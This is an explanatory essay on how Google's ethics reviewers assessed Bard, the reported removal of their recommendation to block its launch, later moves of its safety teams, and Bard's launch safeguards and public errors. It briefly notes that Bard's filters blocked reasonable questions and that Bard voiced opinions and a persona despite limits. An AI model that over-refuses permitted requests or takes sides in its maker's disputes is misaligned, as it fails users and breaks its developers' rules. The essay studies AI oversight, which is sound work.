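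No one has reported what the reviewers thought would make Bard ready, though "not ready" suggests that something could. They could have recommended waiting two weeks while engineers fixed the answers on a few dangerous subjects, or keeping Bard off the market until someone solved hallucination. Google's 2022 update says that most reviews ended in approval for launch once the product team applied the reviewers' suggestions. The two reviewers may have asked for specific changes, and some of the launch safeguards may have been their suggestions.

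It is also unclear whether the reviewers saw the revised document before Gennai sent it, and whether it still carried their names. Both versions, and any message Gennai sent with the final one, would settle most of these questions.

### Should a manager be able to revise a risk evaluation?

There are good reasons to let a director change what reviewers write, since reviewers make mistakes and the director is responsible for the team's work. Gennai also knew the subject. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* credits her with co-writing the AI Principles in 2017, after leading user research in its Trust and Safety group.

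Her accuser, a former employee, provided the strongest evidence that reviews needed checking, telling Fox Business that many reviewers had no background in AI or technology and did not understand how the products worked. Staff allocated cases through a system called Case Assessment and Operation Sync, or CHAOS, which was really an online form. It sent no alerts, and a review had no deadline unless someone specified that the product was about to launch, so a case could sit with a person who was away from the office. If the reviews were that haphazard, a director who forwarded them unread would have been negligent.

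Consistency is another argument. The central team carried out hundreds of reviews in 2022, and Google wanted its new framework to produce "clearer standards of acceptable risk". The two reviewers on a case know that product closely, but a director sees many products and can notice when one pair wants to block something that another pair would have passed with a disclaimer. Without that comparison, the outcome would depend partly on which reviewers took the case.

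Google's handling of its image generators is an example of a well-founded revision. Reviewers recognised that pictures of people could lead to deepfakes, harmful stereotypes and pornography, and Google at first blocked the models from generating people, even in internal tests. Employees complained, partly because other companies' models had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and checked whether existing software could identify the photorealistic ones. The software worked well, so they relaxed the rule to allow people as long as no photorealistic face appeared. The 2022 update describes the original restriction, the test and the new rule, and adds that the risk of stereotyping remained. Google still decided not to release the Imagen model to the public without further safeguards.

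Google's progress update for 2023 describes a discussion that weighed the danger of deepfakes against the benefit of realistic images to small businesses and creators, and ended in an agreement to release the technology with strict testing and filters. Readers can follow that reasoning even if they disagree with the outcome, but there is no comparable public explanation of which assumptions in the Bard evaluation were inaccurate or how Gennai knew.

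The main argument against letting a manager revise an evaluation is that she may be under pressure her reviewers are not. Gennai had heard Google's top lawyer tell executives that releasing AI was the company's priority. Her corrections may all have been right. But a person in her position has a reason to find the errors that make a product look too dangerous and to overlook the ones that make it look too safe. (That she added risks of her own counts against this suspicion, though how much depends on how serious they were.)

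Editing an evaluation can also mislead the people who decide, even when every remaining sentence is true. Suppose half of all products under review are unsafe, and reviewers recommend blocking 80% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. The chance that a product is unsafe is then about 89% if reviewers recommended blocking it and about 18% if they didn't. If a director removes a recommendation to block without telling the leaders, they will assume the chance is about 18% when it is about 89%.

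The figures are made up, but they show why it matters whether the leaders knew of the rule Gennai described. If they knew that an evaluation of an experiment never included a recommendation, they would not have taken its absence as a good sign. They would have started from 50% and adjusted that estimate using the list of risks. In that case, removing the recommendation did less damage, and any softening of the severity ratings did more, because the leaders had only the ratings to rely on.

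Removing a recommendation also harms later reviews. Google compares its process to case law, in which reviewers apply precedents and each decision can become a new one. When a higher court reverses a judgment, the original stays on file, so lawyers can see what the higher court rejected and why. Reviewers assessing the next chatbot could learn much more from an evaluation that kept the recommendation to block the launch, along with a written decision to launch anyway, than from one with no trace of the objection.

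Reviewers who expect their director to delete an unwelcome conclusion may stop writing one, and then even a leader who asks for the original evaluation won't see that conclusion. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that in ethical AI work "you were literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready". Other ethics employees said it had become futile to speak up.

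Most of the benefits of revision don't require changing the reviewers' text. Gennai could have sent their evaluation to the leaders unchanged, with a signed note listing the wrong assumptions, the risks they had missed and her reasons for disagreeing with the recommendation. The leaders would have had more to read, and they might have given the word "block" more weight than she thought it deserved. Reviewers who know that leaders will read their words might also start writing to protect themselves, recommending against anything that could later embarrass them, but a director can point that out in the same note. If Google's rules did forbid a recommendation on an experiment, she could have returned the document and asked the two reviewers to remove the recommendation themselves, giving them a chance to object before the leaders decided.

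## What ethics staff were told, and where their teams were moved

The two reviewers who recommended blocking Bard in March 2023 had probably already heard that Google wanted to release AI products faster. Three months earlier, their director, Jen Gennai, had told the team which standards might have to be relaxed. Bloomberg quotes her from that meeting, and The New York Times reviewed a recording in which she describes pressure from her superiors. These are the best evidence of what ethics staff heard because they preserve her own words. Employees told reporters about other instructions, but the evidence for these is weaker because the articles only paraphrase them. The opinions of former employees are weaker still, since two of the three best known had left Google before Bard existed.

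### What Gennai said about fairness scores

Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready to launch, Bloomberg reported. In some, such as child safety, a product had to reach 100%. At the December 2022 meeting, Gennai told her team that Google might not have time to wait for perfection in the others. Her example was fairness, Google's term for reducing bias in its products. "'Fairness' may not be, we have to get to 99 percent," she said. She thought "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch.

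Bloomberg doesn't say whether it heard a recording, but it prints the remarks as direct speech. The first sentence is garbled enough to look like a transcript, since someone quoting her from memory would probably have tidied it up. Her statement to Bloomberg, as printed, addressed the Bard evaluation and did not dispute the quotation.

Her meaning is much less clear, because the reports don't explain what the scores measured. The table gives some hypothetical possibilities.

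| If the score was | a score of 80% would mean |
|---|---|
| The share of test questions answered without bias | One answer in five was biased |
| The share of required fairness tasks completed | The team had finished eight tasks out of ten |
| Performance for the worst-served group, as a share of the best-served | A system that understood 95% of one group's words understood 76% of another's |

If the score counted answers, a drop from 99% to 80% would mean 20 times as many biased answers. If it counted tasks, a product at 80% might have no bias problem, or a severe one that nobody had looked for yet. Her 99% may have been the existing threshold or just her way of saying "nearly perfect".

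Even a score with a known meaning can miss the most important failure. In 2015, Google's Photos service labelled images of a Black software developer and a friend as "gorillas". The same software could still have labelled 99% of all pictures correctly. Three years later, according to Bloomberg, Google said it had removed all results for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" instead of fixing the underlying technology. A test for those labels alone would then have given the service a perfect score, although the software was no better at recognising people.

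The 100% threshold for child safety has a similar limit if it refers to test questions, because it covers only the questions someone thought to ask. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer one time in 100 still has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-question test.

In Bloomberg's account, the reason Gennai gave for setting different thresholds for different harms was time. Nothing in the account of the December meeting suggests that Google had learned anything new about bias. By contrast, before Google relaxed its ban on generating pictures of people, researchers had run a test showing that they could contain part of the risk. Different thresholds are still reasonable, because some injuries to a child can't be undone, whereas a company can often correct a biased job description after a user complains. People also disagree about what a fair answer is, so 99% may be out of reach however hard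 a company tries.

She was also speaking hesitantly, and about product launches in general. No one has reported Bard's fairness score or the threshold it had to meet. The quotation is therefore strong evidence that the head of the review team was preparing her staff for a lower standard, but only weak evidence that Google applied one to Bard. If it did, the racial stereotyping that a former employee remembers in early prototypes should have shown up in a fairness score.

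### Walker's "company priority"

Gennai also attended a meeting between Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, and the executives of the Advanced Technology Review Council, who had the final say on the hardest cases. In the recording reviewed by The New York Times, she told her staff that the meeting had been "Kent talking at" the executives. She quoted him as saying "This is the company priority", and then "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

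Gennai doesn't seem to have heard Walker's "What are your concerns?" as a real question, since she said he was talking "at" the executives. He may have meant it as one, wanting them to list their objections so that Google could deal with them and move on together. She also said he told them to fast-track AI projects, which agrees with the January 2023 report about the "Green Lane" for faster reviews.

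According to Gennai, some of the executives answered that they would maintain safety standards. She is also the source for Walker's pressure, so a reader who accepts that account has no good reason to dismiss this one. The executives' answer matters because they had the power to stop a product, which Gennai's reviewers probably lacked. But their promise is hard to interpret without knowing which standards they meant. An executive could insist on 100% for child safety, accept 80% for fairness, and truthfully say that safety standards had not changed.

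Walker was also president of global affairs, the division that Gennai's team had joined in 2022. The reviewers' director, who told them that releasing AI was the company priority, was therefore repeating what the head of their division had said. A reviewer who wanted to block a generative AI product would have known that the people above them wanted it released, although none of this amounted to an order to approve Bard.

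### What employees said they were told

Current and former workers told Bloomberg that ethics staff were told not to get in the way of the generative AI tools in development or try to kill any of them. Bloomberg doesn't say who gave the instruction or when, or whether anyone wrote it down.

"Don't try to kill it" would still let reviewers demand changes to a product, which is close to the role Google described in its 2022 progress update, where the harshest outcome was a rework. "Don't get in the way" is broader, because nearly every serious demand delays a launch. It also resembles "let's get in line", so the recording and the interviews may both reflect the same message. Someone who heard Gennai retell what Walker said could have described it to Bloomberg as an instruction to stay out of the way.

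In March 2023, the two reviewers recommended in writing against Bard's release, so the instruction not to kill products did not stop them, if it ever reached them. According to two people, Gennai then removed the recommendation, which is more consistent with such an instruction.

Bloomberg's other examples are about working conditions. One former employee asked to work on fairness in machine learning and was discouraged so much that it affected a performance review. Managers complained that the fairness work interfered with the person's "real work". The account is first-hand but concerns one employee in an unnamed team. Bloomberg places it some time after Google reorganised its responsible AI work in 2021, so it may have happened before ChatGPT's release and be unrelated to Google's race to catch up.

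Employees also said that Google kept the teams building AI features apart, which made it hard for ordinary staff to see what the company was working on. Together with the new rules on mailing lists and internal channels, this could have unintentionally weakened the review process. Most ethics reviews were voluntary at the time, and some employees asked the ethics staff for advice even when they didn't have to. But engineers couldn't suggest a review of another team's project if they didn't know about it, and reviewers couldn't offer to help.

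Google said the rules on internal channels were meant to reduce toxicity, but Bloomberg's reporters, in their own judgement, called this a "pretext". In an April 2024 memo, *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told staff that Google was a business and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He also praised the company's open discussion and said it was important to preserve it. The memo does not forbid criticism of a product, although an employee might wonder whether a post saying "please do not launch" counts as disruptive.

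Some employees thought the ethics process had too much influence. When explaining why Google had been slow to market, people in product and engineering tended to cite its public commitment to ethics. One former employee told Bloomberg that before the "code red," engineers could have trouble getting access to the company's most advanced models, so they tried out ideas on other companies' models first. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" from the pressure OpenAI created. People with this experience might have seen telling reviewers to stay out of the way as an overdue correction.

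### The verdicts of former employees

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google manager, told Bloomberg that "AI ethics has taken a back seat". She had left Google in 2019 and could not have seen what happened to the Bard evaluation. She also said that ethics work eventually fails unless a company places it above profit and growth. Few companies would meet that condition, so her remark is little help in judging whether Google got worse in 2023, but it does explain why critics care where a company puts its reviewers.

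Margaret Mitchell described frustration among people doing ethical work and a feeling of "what are we even doing?" Google had pushed her out in February 2021, two months after her colleague Timnit Gebru, so she was presumably repeating what people still at the company had told her. More than a dozen current and former employees called those two departures a turning point. If so, some of the demoralisation that Bloomberg found in 2023 began two years earlier and was not caused by ChatGPT.

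Mitchell also said that people would do worse work in such an atmosphere "even if there aren't firm directives at Google to stop doing ethical work", allowing for the possibility that no such order existed. Her remark is consistent with workers' reports of an instruction not to kill generative AI tools, because a company can let its ethicists keep working while making it plain that their conclusions must not stop a launch. But it is a reason not to read the instruction as an order to stop reviewing.

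El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi is the best witness of the three because he stayed until February 2023 and described something that happened to him. A professor who worked part-time at Google, he had co-written a paper using mathematical theorems to argue that the largest AI models can't be both robust and private. The New York Times reports that Google refused to let him publish it in January 2022, asked for substantial changes, and later warned its own executives of similar privacy problems in a presentation. In Bloomberg's version, Google questioned his use of its name on the paper and he volunteered to drop the name. In both accounts the paper came out under his academic affiliation, but they differ on how much pressure Google applied.

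He resigned, citing "research censorship" among his reasons, and told Bloomberg that to stay at Google "you have to serve the system and not contradict it". His experience is good evidence of how Google treated an unwelcome research paper, but publication reviews were separate from product launches, and the dispute began ten months before ChatGPT came out. The dispute suggests that Google was already wary of criticism of large models when it was still reluctant to release them.

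### Google's reply and the January layoffs

Google spokesman Brian Gabriel responded to both April articles. He told The New York Times that "we continue to make responsible A.I. a top priority", and told Bloomberg that Google was still investing in the teams that applied its AI Principles.

Gabriel's statement and everything in Gennai's recording can both be true, since a company can have several top priorities. But Gennai quoted Walker as calling the release of AI *the* company priority. In its reply, Google didn't say which would take priority if reviewers found that a product it badly wanted to release was unsafe.

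The claim about investment is easier to check, and the evidence is mixed. Bloomberg reported that the responsible AI team lost at least three people in the January 2023 layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. That is a small number out of about 12,000 layoffs, but losing the head of governance makes the cut more serious than the number alone would. Bloomberg doesn't make clear whether these people worked for Gennai or in Marian Croak's research group.

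Google's best evidence is the number of AI Principles reviews, which more than doubled to over 500 in 2023. Gennai's team had about 30 people at the end of that year. If all of them did reviews and each review took two people, as Bard's did, each member would have worked on about 33 that year, or one every week and a half. The reviewers' load was probably heavier, because some of the 30 must have had other duties. Google reviewed far more products than before, but these figures don't show whether it reviewed each one carefully.

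The team couldn't block Bard, but it did change it in at least one way. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* cites a company report that credits the team with a decision to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns, so that users would be less likely to treat the chatbot as human. This addressed one of the team's documented worries, that people could become emotionally attached to a chatbot. In February 2023, Google had asked the employees testing Bard to write its answers in the first person, so the limit either came later or was only partial.

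### Where Google put its reviewers

Google has moved its AI reviewers repeatedly since 2022. The most recent move became public in August 2026, when Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal reported on an internal email announcing it. Drecksler (2026) summarised her report in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs*, and the free-expression non-profit Blueprint for Free Speech did so in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

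| When | Who moved | New home | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The Responsible Innovation team | The compliance office in global affairs | More centralised governance across products |
| January 2024 | About 90% of the same team | Trust and safety, also in global affairs | A central place in work already built into product reviews |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google's research division | Google DeepMind | Closeness to where engineers build the models |
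| September 2026 | About 90 AI responsibility staff at Google DeepMind | Global affairs | Bringing the responsibility teams closer together |

Some members of Gennai's team disliked the first move. They feared that in a compliance office they would spend more effort protecting Google and less preventing harm to its users. The former employee who later spoke to Fox Business said this happened, but no other witness has publicly confirmed it.

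The team then lost its most important cases, and later its people. In April 2023, a month after Bard's launch, Google combined its Google Brain research group with DeepMind, the AI laboratory it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind. By the end of that year, the laboratory's own Responsibility and Safety Council was reviewing the company's most advanced models, including Gemini, which was behind Google's next chatbot. Gennai's team was no longer responsible for those models but still reviewed other projects.

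Gennai left her post in January 2024. Sara Tangdall, the team's lead AI principles ethics specialist, left Google the same month for the software company Salesforce. Google then split the remaining staff, leaving about three people in place and moving about 27 to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services. Nobody seems to have lost their job. Some of those affected said Google had not told them how AI Principles reviews would work in future, and Gabriel declined to explain this to WIRED. Also in January, Pichai emailed staff his priorities for 2024, with responsible AI development at the top.

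The split may have weakened the reviewers less than it seemed to. Before it, a product team could usually decide whether to ask for an ethics review. Gabriel said that trust and safety work was "baked into our product reviews and plans", which suggests that product teams would find it harder to avoid. Pichai added in his April memo that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features and investing more in testing. If Google did this, a former member of Gennai's team might have had more influence over an ordinary product in 2024 than in 2022. However, Google lost a small group whose main job was to ask whether it should release something at all.

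In his memo, Pichai also moved the responsible AI teams in the research division, where Croak's group had worked, into Google DeepMind. He wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled" and expected the change to make responsibility clearer. After April 2024, Google had some specialists alongside the model builders and others in global affairs with the lawyers and policy staff.

The 2026 move took about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs. They test Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, such as whether a model would help someone make a weapon. They also study the psychological effects of chatbots on users. It is unclear how many of them had joined DeepMind in the 2024 transfer. Google scheduled the move for early September as part of a wider reorganisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs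 in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

Google DeepMind had already changed leaders on 5 August, when its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become its chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over. Neither Pichai's nor Hassabis's message to staff, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, mentions the responsibility team, but Pichai wrote that the laboratory had to "continue to move fast". Five days later, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described the laboratory as falling behind. As in the winter of 2022, Google was changing its safety arrangements while trying to catch up.

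The staff told managers that the move would make their research less independent and limit what they could see of the work on Gemini. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying at DeepMind, and Google refused. Google told The Wall Street Journal, in a reply quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech, that many of its teams worked on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". An unsigned Daily News summary, *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, adds that the team would keep its access to DeepMind's computers, and that other teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security would stay at the laboratory.

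### Independence and access

Reviewers need enough independence that the people who want a launch can't punish them for an unwelcome finding or rewrite it. They also need early access to the model and enough knowledge of how engineers built it to guess where it might fail. Independence is hard to combine with that access and knowledge. Reviewers who sit with the engineers may hear about a change the day someone makes it, but they work for a manager whose success depends on releasing the model. If they work in another division, they have less to fear from that manager but may find out about the change too late.

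Independence is a good argument for the 2026 move. Kavukcuoglu runs both Gemini's development and the Gemini app, so at DeepMind the people testing Gemini for dangers worked under the executive responsible for releasing it. In its own technical reports, Google treats it as a strength when an evaluator works outside the development team. Google could have defended the transfer this way, but in its statement to The Wall Street Journal it mentioned only bringing teams together.

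Global affairs is independent of the engineers but not of the company. It handles lobbying and public policy, so it has an interest in what some of the team's studies find. If the team found that long conversations with Gemini left some lonely users worse off, a lawmaker could cite the study in support of a new rule that Google's lobbyists might be opposing. A manager could weaken the research without falsifying anything, by asking for another round of checks or suggesting a less sensitive topic next time. The weapons tests carry less of this risk, because a policy department also has strong reasons to learn of such a danger before a government does.

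Losing access could do more damage to the weapons tests. A tester with enough computing power can ask a finished model thousands of questions. Choosing the right questions is harder, and it helps to know, for example, that engineers have just added a large collection of chemistry papers to the training data. Testers who share an office with the engineers learn such things in conversation, while those in another division depend on someone remembering to tell them, so continued use of DeepMind's computers would address only part of the staff's complaint.

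Bard's reviewers worked in global affairs, and their experience doesn't favour placing reviewers there. Working apart from the product teams did not protect them from pressure to release AI, because that pressure came through the head of their own division. They may also have lacked access, if the former employee was right that staff asked to examine Bard's data and Google refused. But one case with disputed facts isn't enough to show that the division was the cause. Reviewers in the research division would have worked for executives who wanted Bard released just as much, and Pichai's wishes would still have reached them by another route.

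A review team's formal powers probably matter more than its place in the company. A team with the right to stop a release can do its job from almost anywhere, provided it sees the model in time. Google described the responsibility teams in its 2026 statement as able to "inform" safety. If Google chose that word carefully, the teams only advise, as Bard's reviewers appear to have done, and their influence depends on whether the people who decide on Gemini's releases receive their findings unaltered.

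## Google's own account of its testing and safeguards

Google has not published the risk evaluation, but it has written a good deal about how it prepared Bard. Hsiao and Collins's announcement and a memo from Pichai to staff both date from launch day. Google also wrote an overview of Bard for the launch. A Korean version, signed by senior vice president James Manyika, followed in April. Google's progress update on its AI Principles covers 2023 and includes a case study of Bard. These documents are good evidence of which safeguards Google built and which risks it was willing to admit, but weaker evidence about the testing, because outsiders can't check descriptions such as "extensive".

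### Testing before the launch

Pichai opened Bard to outside testers on 6 February, eight days before the staff test began. In his launch-day memo, printed in full in Business Today's *'Things can go wrong'* (2023), he said there were 10,000 of them, "from a variety of backgrounds and perspectives". Google employees therefore made up about eight in nine of all testers.

Google doesn't say in any of these documents what the outsiders found. In the progress update, it writes that the Bard team learned from the trusted testers' use and made adjustments "as needed". The outsiders' opinions would be useful because they had no careers at Google to protect and had not just watched 12,000 colleagues lose their jobs. But Google had hand-picked them, as Liedtke notes, and may have picked people who liked its products.

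Google also used adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which testers asked Bard the questions they thought most likely to produce a bad answer. Manyika (2023), in *멈추지 않는 바드의 발전* (roughly, "Bard's unceasing progress"), describes a red team of product experts and social scientists who probed Bard for errors, unfairness and possible harm. He presents this as continuing work, and the progress update adds that "extensive" adversarial testing took place before the launch. Such tests are good at finding faults but can't show how often ordinary users will encounter them, because the testers choose unusually difficult questions.

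The most detailed description of the testing is in a "system card" at the back of the progress update. Google's AI Principles, trust and safety, and responsible AI teams write large sets of hostile or sensitive questions and count how often Bard answers unsafely. The trust and safety team then checks that the rates "meet launch goals". This is much closer to a proper release test than the February staff test was, because it uses prepared questions, counts unsafe answers and sets a limit on them. However, the card covers only the version of Bard released in December 2023, which ran on a new model, so it doesn't show whether Google tested the same way in March.

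In the card's one passage about the first launch, Google says that the AI Principles team assessed Bard's risks and that the team's recommendations led to more staff testing and adversarial testing before the "initial experimental rollout". This is presumably the review in which two employees advised against releasing Bard. Google describes the results of the recommendations it followed but does not mention any recommendation to block the launch.

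The timing is also odd, because if the recommendations came from the evaluation submitted in March, the extra testing had to fit into less than three weeks. The reviewers may have asked for some of it earlier. The passage still supports Google's claim that its internal critics influenced how it released Bard.

### The safeguards that users met

On the day before the launch, Google demonstrated Bard to a journalist in London. The resulting article, which appeared in SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023), and Google's own documents describe these safeguards:

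| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on content | Requests for illegal, harmful or sexually explicit material | Wrong answers on permitted subjects |
| Cap on exchanges | Long conversations that turn strange | A false answer to the first question |
| Three drafts of each answer | The impression that one answer is authoritative | A mistake that all three drafts share |
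| "Google it" button | Errors the user decides to check | Errors the user doesn't suspect |
| Pop-up warning and notices | Too much trust in Bard generally | Not knowing which answer is wrong |
| Limits on humanlike talk | Users mistaking Bard for a person | Any error of fact |

The filters worked in some obvious cases. In the London demonstration, Bard refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail or spot signs of cancer. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it also refused to produce misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines when a Bloomberg reporter tested it.

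These refusals all depend on the subject of the request. Unless Google had listed diving as a forbidden subject, a filter of this kind would let through an answer about how fast a diver should surface, whether it was right or wrong. Google deals with factual errors separately in its content policy, where it tells product teams to aim for answers grounded in "authoritative, consensus facts", which is much harder to enforce. As late as July 2024, Manyika and Hsiao conceded in *An overview of the Gemini app* that language models were "not yet fully capable" of telling accurate information from inaccurate on their own.

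Google limited users to a handful of messages per Bard session but wouldn't disclose the exact number. A chatbot predicts each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so one strange reply makes another more likely. The cap may have worked, since an employee who had tested Bard told Vox, as quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that nobody the employee knew had got it to say "unhinged things", though it would say false things.

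To keep Bard from talking like a person, Google also limited its use of personal pronouns and restricted its claims to be human. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* attributes the pronoun decision to the Responsible Innovation team. In its 2023 progress update, Google doesn't name the team and writes only that "we" tested for situations in which people might mistake Bard for a human.

These limits were loose at first. According to Fortune (2023), when the Associated Press tried Bard in launch week, Bard repeatedly said it believed it would become a force for good, and said its creators had thought Shakespeare "would be a good role model for me". On launch day, Bard told the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong that it hoped a court would break up Google's monopoly. A Google spokesperson told Prakash that Bard was not supposed to take sides on subjective questions. Google was stricter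 with the AI answers it began testing in its search engine later that year, and trained those models not to take on a persona.

### The argument for an experiment

Google never set out its case for releasing Bard in one place. Pieced together from the launch documents and executives' remarks, it goes like this:

1. Some failures appear only when many people use a chatbot, and engineers need those people's feedback to fix them.
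2. A limited release keeps the harm from such failures small.
3. Warnings let users allow for the errors that remain.
4. Google should therefore release Bard early, as a limited and clearly labelled experiment.

Pichai explained the need for wide use most plainly in his memo. As more people tried Bard, he wrote, "they'll surprise us. Things will go wrong." He called their feedback "critical to improving the product". Earlier that month, he had told a staff meeting that such products get better the more people use them, according to a news report that the U.S. Department of Justice has published as a court exhibit.

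He was right that testing misses things. If each of the 90,000 testers asked Bard 20 questions, and one answer in ten million contained a serious fault, there would be about an 84% chance that no tester encountered it. A million users each asking 20 questions a day would together encounter it about twice a day.

But this is a reason to release a chatbot whose *known* faults are tolerable. Employees had already reported Bard's faulty advice on landing a plane and scuba diving, so Google didn't need the public to discover those faults. It could have asked a pilot and a diving instructor whether they were fixed.

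The public is also bad at reporting dangerous answers, because the people who most need the advice are the least able to see that it is wrong. If one recipient in 100 recognises a dangerous answer and reports it, Google gets on average one report for every 100 dangerous answers. If a diving instructor tests Bard and catches half of them, each report takes two dangerous answers, and the instructor won't follow either. (Both reporting rates are made up, but the gap between an expert and a holidaymaker is surely large.)

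A company's own testers could have found some of the failures that turn up in public. Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after journalists published its bizarre replies, and Google launched Bard with a similar limit. The public did expose the problem, which supports Pichai in one way, but Microsoft could have found it by asking some testers to keep talking to the chatbot for two hours.

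Google first offered Bard through a waiting list in the United States and Britain. At the launch, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, said Google would collect feedback from the first users and "ramp it up over time" accordingly, SecurityInfoWatch reported. By December 2023, Google offered Bard in English in more than 170 countries and territories.

Having fewer users reduces the total number of harmful answers, but not the risk to each user. A diver given bad instructions is no safer because only 100,000 other people have access. The limit also conflicts with the first premise, because if 90,000 testers have missed a fault, Google probably needs a much larger group to find it, which would expose more people.

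Expanding in stages is a sensible answer to that problem if bad results at one stage can stop the next. Google didn't publish how many people it would admit, how many failures it would tolerate or what would make it pause. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told MIT Technology Review that calling Bard an experiment was "a PR trick" that companies use to reach millions of customers while avoiding accountability. That is too harsh for a launch with a waiting list and a real cap on use. But she has a point about accountability, because researchers in an ordinary experiment decide beforehand which result would count against them.

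The London demonstration was a best case for warnings. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, asked Bard to write an invitation to his child's birthday party, and it included the street address of a gym. Krawczyk didn't know the name of the street, so he clicked "Google it" and found that the address was correct. He knew which detail to check and could check it quickly, and a mistake would have sent some children to the wrong street.

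Someone asking how to dive safely may not know which number to doubt, and a general warning can't help them because it applies equally to Bard's true and false answers. Checking every answer removes much of the benefit of having a chatbot, and the warning doesn't protect users who check nothing. The system card also lists a sentence in Bard's privacy notice as one of Google's safeguards. It tells people not to rely on Bard for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice, but few people read a privacy notice before asking a question.

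Showing three drafts of an answer is a better idea than giving a general warning, because differences between the drafts show readers which details are doubtful. Krawczyk said that a single answer carries a "sense of authoritativeness". But all three drafts come from the same model, so if it has learned something false, they may all repeat it and seem to confirm one another.

Google's argument is persuasive for low-stakes uses such as writing party invitations and for faults that nobody has found yet, but much less so for potentially fatal advice that testers had already reported. Google did not explain in its launch documents why those reports were not a reason to wait.

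### Which risks Google admitted, and what it left out

Google was open about the kinds of mistakes Bard made. Hsiao and Collins warned of stereotypes and of false information delivered with confidence. In a *60 Minutes* interview quoted by Murray (2023), Pichai agreed that Google was getting a lot of hallucinations, "which is expected", and called it "a matter of intense debate" whether anyone could solve the problem. Manyika and Hsiao's 2024 overview lists six limitations, including bias, false claims to have feelings, and filters that block reasonable questions or let bad answers through. They also mention that the chatbot had suggested a book that doesn't exist.

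None of these documents gives a failure rate for Bard. The system card mentions launch goals but gives no figures. It also says that safety training for Gemini Pro, the model behind the December version, dealt with "a majority of identified text harm cases", which could be any share above half.

In a note at the end of the card, Google says that its safety strategy is commercially sensitive and that publishing it could put users at risk. This is a fair reason to withhold details of how a filter recognises a forbidden request, since an attacker could use them to get around it, but a poor reason to withhold an overall failure rate, which wouldn't reveal which test questions the chatbot failed.

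Google's progress update also omits the reviewers' dissent. In it, Google writes that it releases generative AI to the public only after a product has "incorporated recommended or conditional mitigations". This could be true of Bard even if reviewers had advised against launching it, because that advice is not a mitigation. Someone who read only the update would conclude that the reviewers asked for improvements and got them.

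The update dates Bard's "initial launch" to May in one place and to early 2023 on the next page. The May date introduces a list of launch safeguards, so readers can't tell from the list alone which of them existed on 21 March. Hsiao and Collins's post does confirm the "Google it" button and the cap on exchanges.

### Who can stop a launch now

Google has since become somewhat clearer about who decides whether to release a model. In its February 2025 report, Google (2025) referred to "leadership reviews" before and after launch. A year later, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) named Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that "approves model releases". The forum can presumably refuse them too, but Google doesn't say who sits on it, what standard a model must meet, or whether a safety reviewer who objects can block a release or even submit a written objection to the forum.

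Products built on the models go through a different process. Google describes expert risk reviews and several "application-focused" forums for them, but doesn't say that any of these must approve a launch. This is the more important gap for a case like Bard, a new product built on a model, LaMDA, that Google had already reviewed many times. Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members, which advises on long-term risks from AI as capable as people.

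Google published a report explaining why it considered its Gemini 3 model safe to release, and it brought in outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute. That is far more than it published about Bard, but the report's thresholds cover severe dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and bad diving advice would fall far below them.

The 2026 report also predates that year's reorganisation. If Google went ahead with the September move, about 90 of the people who test its models for danger now work in global affairs. The forum that approves those models is still at DeepMind, unless Google has moved it too.

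## What Bard got wrong in public

Bard's first widely reported mistake appeared in an advertisement six weeks before the public launch. In February 2023 Google published a short animation in which someone asks Bard what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could share with a nine-year-old. Bard credited the telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers had taken such a picture in 2004, as Bove noted in *A robot’s $100 billion error* (2023).

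Alphabet's shares fell 9% on 8 February, and the company lost $100 billion in market value, according to *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (Olson, 2023). Fortune (2023) put the fall at 8%. The loss does not measure how often Bard was wrong. Investors were presumably worried about Google's race with Microsoft, whose own demonstration of its new Bing chatbot turned out to contain errors too.

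The advertisement is better evidence of how carefully Google checked Bard's answers. Google's staff had chosen this exchange to show Bard at its best, and they had time to look up the answer. Still, the mistake was easy to miss. In correcting it, Fortune wrongly wrote that the first planet outside the solar system "was discovered" in 2004, although astronomers had been finding such planets since the 1990s. A parent with a curious child would have had little chance of catching Bard's error.

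Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, later admitted in court that Bard had given "a wrong answer". Verdict reports that she denied Google had rushed the release to beat Microsoft. The error can't show whether Google did, because Google published the advertisement before the company-wide staff test began.

The testers complained about a pattern of bad answers, so a single one doesn't prove them right. There is strong outside evidence that Bard was often wrong. Whether it was worse than the chatbots people could already use varied by task, and testing a chatbot can't show that its answers injured anyone.

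### Falsehoods on request

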